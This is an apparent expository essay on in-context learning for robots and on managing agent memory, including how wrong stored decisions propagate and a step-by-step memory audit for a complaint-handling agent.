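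Even among demonstrations of the right task, similarity to the test scene barely predicts whether a demonstration will help. Across the random pools, the average correlation between a pool's similarity to the test scenes and its success rate was 0.10. On a task of putting ketchup in a basket, the demonstration retrieved most often was in the similarity pool for 82% of scenes but ranked 18th of 20 by utility. Another demonstration ranked fourth by utility but was never in that pool.

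We don't yet know what makes a demonstration useful. Li and colleagues tried to predict usefulness from a demonstration's length, the size of its movements and its distance from the query. These features hardly predicted how demonstrations ranked on a new task, with a median correlation of 0.06.

This is compatible with the evidence that similar examples help language models, because selecting by similarity and selecting by measured outcomes serve different purposes. For a new complaint, similarity can determine whether the example shows a refund or a replacement. All 20 robot demonstrations already showed the right task, so choosing by similarity could add little. It is therefore reasonable to use similarity to find cases of the right kind, then measured outcomes to choose among them.

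The shop could take 40 past complaints under one clause of its policy, put random sets of them in the prompt, and score the model's decisions on complaints that staff have carefully reviewed. It should then test the best set on other reviewed complaints. These tests would also reveal the effect that Yao and colleagues found, where near-copies of the request made DeepSeek stricter when those copies had deserved approval. Such cases could be poor examples to show despite their similarity to the request.

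### Whether prediction adds anything to lookup

Van der Merwe and Jha compared GPT-4o with simple programs that calculate an action from the same examples. On the puck task, the best of 20 attempts ended on average 1.3 cm from the target with GPT-4o, 5.3 cm with a straight-line fit to the same 20 examples, and 10.6 cm with an average of the five nearest examples, so GPT-4o was doing more than averaging nearby examples. When the target, rather than the puck, changed from task to task, the straight-line fit did slightly better than GPT-4o, at 2.2 cm against 2.5 cm.

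Xu, Cai and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026). They turned a single robot demonstration into a table with one row per moment. Each row holds a compressed description of the camera images and the arm's position, and its label describes the next eight actions. TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model never trained on robot data, predicts the label for the current moment. The robot executes those eight actions, and the process repeats. The accompanying table gives success rates on new tasks from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and Meta-World.

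| Method | Features and labels | LIBERO | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Shared | 62.7% | 49.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | Shared | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| Linear model | Shared | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| Retrieve and Play | Its own | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| VINN (averages ten neighbours) | Its own | 25.7% | 39.1% |

Only the predictor changes across the first three rows, so they show that prediction can do much better than lookup from the same examples. But lookup can reach more than 14.1% on Meta-World, since two lookup methods that used other image features and chose one action at a time reached 38% to 39%. TabICLv2 beats the best lookup method on each benchmark by about 21 points on LIBERO and 10 on Meta-World.

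Which method does better also depends on the length of the action chunk. On LIBERO's object tasks, copying the nearest neighbour beat TabICLv2 by 57.1% to 39.3% when both chose one action at a time. When they chose eight actions at a time, TabICLv2 won by 70.2% to 65.8%.

More demonstrations helped both approaches, probably because a single demonstration covers so few of the positions a robot may get into. Going from one to five raised TabICLv2 from 62.7% to 81.3% on LIBERO and Retrieve and Play from 41.8% to 56.8%.

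Xu and colleagues also kept the starting scene the same and changed only the demonstration, which showed the robot opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet or putting it on a plate. TabICLv2 completed the demonstrated task 75.6% of the time and Retrieve and Play 48.3%. Three policies trained on robot data to follow demonstrations did so at most 4.4% of the time. They completed a task from their training instead in 5 to 87 of each policy's 180 runs. Any team with an in-context policy can use this test to check quickly whether it repeats tasks from training when shown a different one.

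Like the tabular model that Miftachov and colleagues built around kernel regression, TabICLv2 may owe its success to a good measure of similarity. Its lead therefore doesn't show that it has stopped relying on similar cases. Xu and colleagues tested control only in simulation, and each prediction took almost a second on a fast graphics card.

### When a demonstration lowers success

A language model can also control a robot directly by naming the position to which the arm should move next. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a single demonstration gives no overall gain in this setting. The finding comes from *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports worse results than "no gain" suggests.

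Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. The model saw camera images and chose the arm's targets, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. They compared the model's performance on 340 task-layout pairs with and without a demonstration from another layout of the same task.

| Demonstration | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 of 340 | 22.9% |
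| Images and arm positions | 61 of 340 | 17.9% |
| Description in text | 44 of 340 | 12.9% |

Assuming the runs are independent, the 10-point drop with text is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point drop with images could be. Demonstrations also barely helped on the hardest tasks, which Astra never completed without one. Among 150 episodes of these tasks, it succeeded twice with images and never with text.

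Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Astra may already understand the task but fail because its movements are imprecise, so a demonstration adds little. The standard prompt already described each task and how the benchmark scores it. Astra may also copy positions from the demonstration into a scene where the objects are elsewhere, much as a cloned policy reaches for where the mug used to be. Of the two, only copying would directly explain a drop, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as the longer prompt. One could test for copying by moving the objects in the demonstration while keeping the robot's scene fixed, then checking whether the arm's first targets move with them.

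### Showing part of a demonstration when the robot needs it

Bao and colleagues let the model choose which part of a demonstration to see and when. They also used GPT-6 Astra, but in HarnessVLA, a system where the language model plans and a trained robot policy carries out the grasps.

Their method splits the demonstration into phases at each grasp, release, and opening or closing of a drawer or door. Before acting, the agent sees 16 still frames from the whole task and a written list of the phases. During the task, it can request a clip of up to 20 frames showing a particular phase or moment. The agent is instructed to find objects in its own camera images rather than take positions from the demonstration. This guards against the copying that Zhang and colleagues suspect, though nobody has tested the instruction separately.

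In one run, the robot closed its gripper on top of a coffee pot and failed to lift it. The agent requested the clip of the grasp, which showed the demonstrator taking the pot by its handle. It then found the handle in its own view and tried again successfully.

The comparison below uses LIBERO-PRO's longest tasks.

| What the agent sees | Changed instruction | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes from earlier attempts only | 85% | 72% |
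| Notes and still frames | 86% | 74% |
| Notes and the whole video | 84% | 66% |
| Notes, still frames, phase list and clips on request | 90% | 84% |

Still frames and the whole video made little difference or did harm, which fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues. The version with clips did best, but it ran for only 50 episodes per column, so a single episode changes the score by two points. The row with only text notes comes from another team's runs, which had 100 episodes per column. The phase list may also explain some of the improvement, since it gives the object moved in each phase and the exact conditions that the simulator checks for success. Bao and colleagues did not test the list without the clips.

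The success rate across all of LIBERO-PRO was 96.5% with the method, compared with 92.6% in the other team's runs without it. Bao and colleagues ran both versions themselves on 120 altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus, and the method raised the number of successes from 104 to 115.

The agent requested at least one clip in 97% of LIBERO-PRO episodes, usually of a grasp or a release. In a sample of 100 requests, 68 came after something had gone wrong and 32 came before a difficult step. It was following instructions to request clips at those times, so this pattern doesn't show that it worked out for itself when a demonstration would help.

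Failed episodes contained 21.2 clip requests on average, compared with 4.3 in successful ones. In the failed episodes, the agent kept watching the same kind of step without being able to carry it out. Each clip also stays in the context, so every later turn takes more computation. Limiting repeat viewings would reduce that computation, and a step that reaches the limit probably needs a better grasping policy more than another demonstration.

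## Managing an agent's memory of its own past actions

So far, staff have made all the decisions in the shop's file. Suppose an agent now answers the complaints, and the program saves each one with the agent's decision. When a similar complaint arrives, the retriever finds the saved one, and the agent reads it before deciding. The program saves the new decision too, whether or not it was right, and the agent may use it as an example for later complaints.

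*Case-based reasoning*, a branch of AI that dates from the 1980s, puts two checks into this loop. Its standard cycle has four steps: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solutions, revise the result to fit the new problem, and retain the new case if it is worth keeping. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, adapt the cycle to language models. They store each case as a problem, a solution, an outcome and metadata such as the date and source. The language model does the reusing and revising, and the agent retains a new case c only if

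U(c, L) ≥ δ,

where L is the existing file, δ is a threshold, and U measures what the case would add, for instance how new it is and how well its solution worked.

One system they describe, DS-Agent, automates data science this way. It runs the full cycle during development, then uses a simpler version in deployment that only adapts past successes. Watson (2024), in *A Case-Based Persistent Memory for a Large Language Model*, proposes a much larger case file that would hold all of a model's conversations, but reports no experiments. The retention formula does not specify who judges whether a solution worked, and the experiments below suggest that the choice of judge matters more than anything else in the loop.

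### Do agents follow their own records?

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, they measured how similar the task was to the retrieved cases and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output.

| Agent | Task | Cases retrieved | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of outputs |
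|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code to answer a question about hospital records | 4 | Closeness of the questions' embeddings | Score from a code-plagiarism detector |
| AgentDriver | Predict a car's path | 1 | Falls exponentially with distance between descriptions of the car's state, goal and recent path | exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Name the type of attack in network traffic | 3 | Based on the average relative difference between traffic features | Closeness of the answers' embeddings |

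In all three agents, output similarity rose with input similarity, which Xiong and colleagues call the *experience-following property*. They found the same pattern when the driving agent ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The paper describes the correlation as strong but gives no coefficient. Its main graphs plot running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and two averages that both rise as the memory fills will look closely related even if individual cases are only loosely related. According to the appendix, the driving measure compares the predicted path with the true path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying. Similar questions also tend to have similar right answers, so even an agent that ignored its memory would show some correlation.

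Changing the stored outputs gives better evidence, for the same reason that editing the labels in the shop's prompt did. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial memory, the agent's success rate dropped within 500 scenes, so it does depend on what its records contain.

### Which cases to store

They then compared four rules for adding cases, starting every agent with the same small memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

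| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Add what an automatic evaluator accepts | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Add only correct cases | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for the first two agents and made no real difference for the third. Storing only correct cases more than doubled the health-records agent's accuracy.

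But the strict rule in the last row requires the true answers, which a deployed agent has only if somebody supplies them. Xiong and colleagues use the rule to stand in for a human reviewer. The automatic evaluator is more realistic, but its results are mixed. It helped greatly with health records, made no measurable difference for network attacks, and made the driving agent perform worse than adding nothing to memory did.

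For driving and network traffic, the evaluator was a language model that judged each output, but for health records it was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. The health records agent got about 750 of its 2,392 questions right but stored about 1,780 new cases, so more than half of the cases it added must have been wrong. The agent still did much better than with a fixed memory, perhaps because the signal kept out runs that had plainly broken down. A simple filter is worth testing for the shop, but one good result elsewhere doesn't show that it will help.

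### How one wrong decision spreads

Wrong cases do more damage in a growing memory than in a fixed prompt because the agent can repeat a wrong decision and store it as a new case. Xiong and colleagues call this *error propagation*. Suppose the shop replaces kettles after thirty days, and its agent copies the decision in the nearest stored case.

| Event | Nearest stored case | Agent's decision | Wrong refunds on file |
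|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint A, day 31 | None close, and the agent miscounts the days | Refund | 1 |
| Complaint B, day 33 | A | Refund | 2 |
| Complaint C, day 36 | B | Refund | 3 |
| A manager finds and deletes A | | | 2 |
| Complaint D, day 34 | B | Refund | 3 |

The agent made only one original mistake. By complaint D, that mistake is no longer in the file, but the agent repeats it from the copies that remain. Checking A before storing it would have prevented the repeated errors.

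To measure the effect in the driving agent, the researchers ran a second version that retrieved the same cases but saw the true path in each. The second version did better from the start, and its lead grew when the agent stored everything or relied on the automatic evaluator. With the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 scenes the agent slightly outperformed the second version.

### Similar cases that are poor guides

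A stored decision can also be correct but unhelpful. A complaint about a leaking kettle may match a stored one almost word for word, even though the earlier customer had a trade contract with different terms. Xiong and colleagues use the term *misaligned experience replay* for records that resemble the new task but whose outputs differ from what the agent ends up producing. Such a record takes the place of a better one in the prompt. The same problem occurred with the robot demonstrations that looked similar to the scene but didn't raise the success rate.

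They tested three rules for deleting records:

- The *periodic* rule deletes a record if the agent has hardly retrieved it lately. For health records, this meant no retrievals in 200 tasks.
- The *history* rule deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it at least about five times and the average result on those tasks was poor.
- The *combined* rule uses both. The paper's formula deletes a record only if it fails both tests, but that would leave more records than either rule alone. The combined memories were the smallest, so the program probably deleted records that failed either test.

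The table shows the results when the strict evaluator controlled both adding and deleting.

| Agent | No deletion | Periodic rule | History rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 38.89 (1,012) | 39.04 (302) | 42.65 (784) | 42.88 (248) |
| Driving | 50.94 (1,178) | 50.94 (467) | 51.81 (846) | 49.81 (323) |
| Network attacks | 63.33 (860) | 61.83 (148) | 67.67 (755) | 63.50 (82) |

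Deleting unused records shrank the memory by 60% to 83% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. The history rule raised accuracy for all three agents. In the health-records agent, the records this rule deleted were about as similar to the new questions as the records it kept, but the agent's code was much less similar to the code in the deleted records than to the code in the kept ones. This fits the account of misaligned replay.

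With the automatic evaluator, the history rule lowered the driving agent's success from 37.04% to 34.02% and the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. An unreliable evaluator that admits bad records will also delete good ones. Even with a reliable evaluator, a record that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will have a poor average, however useful it is. The periodic rule needs no evaluator, so it is safer when outcomes have not been checked.

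### Storing episodes or storing lessons

The memories described so far store *episodes*, each a record of what the agent saw and did on one task. Many agents instead store *lessons*, which a language model writes after reading the episodes. An episode might record a kettle complaint from day 31, the agent's check of the receipt, the replacement and the customer's reply. The lesson might be "replace kettles after thirty days".

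*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes its development in three stages. Agents first stored whole episodes, then corrected or criticised them one at a time, and then extracted general rules from groups of similar ones. The survey gives good reasons for moving away from whole episodes, which take up space, contain mistakes, and can mislead an agent when the context shifts slightly. However, producing lessons from episodes takes extra model calls. According to *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026), reusing an episode verbatim needs none, while summarising it takes one and extracting facts can take one per step.

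Recent experiments mostly favour keeping the episodes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from a version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, where the solver has to work out a rule for changing coloured grids. The model solved all 19 without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, revising the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6%. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, accuracy averaged over ten runs fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

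The researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update to find out which part of the updating lowered its accuracy. The table gives its accuracy after 400 steps.

| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
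| Keep the episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Each rewrite can drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, and the next rewrite starts from that incomplete version. Hiding the old lessons from the model probably helps because it then has to work from the new episode. Even so, the best lessons worked less well than the episodes they came from.

Stronger models' scores also declined when Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and fell to 48%, still above its 40% without memory. Some decline from a peak is expected because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements.

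A lesson can also come back after somebody deletes it. Suppose the shop's agent writes the lesson "refund late kettles" and refunds ten customers because of it. If a manager deletes the lesson, the ten refunds are still on file, and the agent may draw the same lesson from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. In most of the settings they checked, lessons associated with lower success were more common among the descendants of other such lessons. But they don't report how many lessons were in each group, and harder tasks could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence of inheritance.

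Their comparison of memory designs is more informative. Three open models each worked on three sets of simulated tasks (household chores, online shopping and science experiments) over ten rounds of learning.

| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Episodes, with any lesson discarded after one task | 59.9% |

In the last design, the agent keeps its episodes and decides for each task whether to write a temporary lesson from them. It bases this decision on how well each option worked on similar past tasks, so the design's lead over plain episodes may come partly from this choice. A narrower comparison varied only whether the agent kept its lessons after use. Discarding them was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 points. This suggests that lessons can help if the agent writes them for the task at hand,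 and that much of the harm comes from keeping them.

### Lessons drawn from bad luck

A lesson can be wrong even if the agent acted correctly. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a model read about a run in which an agent chose the more reliable of two tools and the tool happened to fail, then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model was given the lesson and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, and chose a tool for the next run. The better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time, and the other 50% to 70%.

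Across 11 current models, a model starting a new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. One more failure would hardly change a similarity-weighted average over all the runs in the log. But the lesson presented a single case as a rule, and the models sometimes followed that rule over the evidence in the log.

The effect was large in some models but small or absent in others, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It was also about four times as large when the log didn't state that failures were independent, where a recent failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had broken. Asking the writer to judge whether the decision had been sound, given what was known at the time, cut the rate to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after success and failure, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to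 change, cut it to 3.1%. Nakayashiki tested one lesson at a time in invented situations, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in real agents.

### When lessons work better

Lessons seem to help more than episodes when the past tasks differ from the new one. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories from five coding benchmarks and tested it on a sixth. GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of the tasks without memory, 53.4% with episodes and 56.0% with general insights. The useful insights were mostly about working habits, such as checking a program's interfaces before editing it. Episodes from other benchmarks contained details that didn't apply.

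The gap between episodes and insights is only about 13 tasks out of roughly 490, so it could be partly chance, but it fits the experience-following property. Copying details from past records helps an agent when those details match the new task and hurts it otherwise. The shop's complaints closely resemble one another, which favours episodes.

An agent can also keep both lessons and full episodes, with each lesson linked to the episode behind it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built such a memory and told the agent to open the original episode when a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another lesson or came from a failed run. On eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. The agent with links was also told when to check them, so the improvement over lessons alone may not come only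 from access to the episodes. The system never rewrote its lessons, which avoids the step that Zhang and colleagues found most damaging.

### Auditing a memory

A higher average score can hide new mistakes, so Lee and colleagues measure two rates. *Gain* is how often the agent succeeds with memory on tasks it usually fails without it. *Regression* is how often it fails with memory on tasks it usually solves without it. Suppose the shop's agent gets 80 of 100 complaints right without memory and 82 with it, because memory fixes 8 of the 20 errors but makes 6 of the 80 correct answers wrong. Gain is then 40% and Regression is 7.5%.

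Some answers would break even without memory, because agents vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues re-ran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved, compared with 4.5% when it had linked lessons. The shop therefore needs extra runs without memory before it can conclude that the memory caused those six broken answers.

An audit could go as follows.

1. **Log every decision with its sources.** Save the complaint, the cases and lessons that were in the prompt, their similarity scores and the agent's decision. Add the outcome when it arrives, and note whether a customer, a member of staff or a model judged it. Link each lesson to the episodes it came from.
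2. **Re-run a fixed set of checked complaints.** Choose complaints that staff have reviewed and keep them out of the memory. Run the agent on each one three times without memory and three times with it, then three more times without it as a baseline. Work out Gain and Regression.
3. **Trace the new failures.** Where the agent is usually right without memory and wrong with it, remove the retrieved items one at a time and run it again. Many failures will have no clear source. When a language model examined 355 such failures for Lee and colleagues, it traced 52% of them to a memory item that the agent had followed.
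4. **Remove a wrong decision together with its possible copies.** Use the log to find every later decision that had the wrong one in its prompt, then every decision that had one of those in its prompt. Take them all out before re-running any, because a single copy left on file can reproduce the error. Being in the prompt doesn't prove that a case had any influence, so restore the decisions that staff, or a second model working from the facts alone, find correct. Delete the lessons drawn from the rest.
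5. **Remove cases that don't help.** Delete those that the agent hasn't retrieved for a few hundred complaints. If staff or customers judged the outcomes, also look at cases with poor results after five or more retrievals, and re-run some of those complaints without the case before deleting it. Keep an archive outside the agent's reach, so that a deletion can be reversed.
6. **Run the checked complaints again.** If Regression hasn't fallen by more than it varies between runs without memory, restore the useful-looking cases from the archive and check the rule for adding new ones. A memory that still accepts wrong decisions will soon need the same clean-up again.
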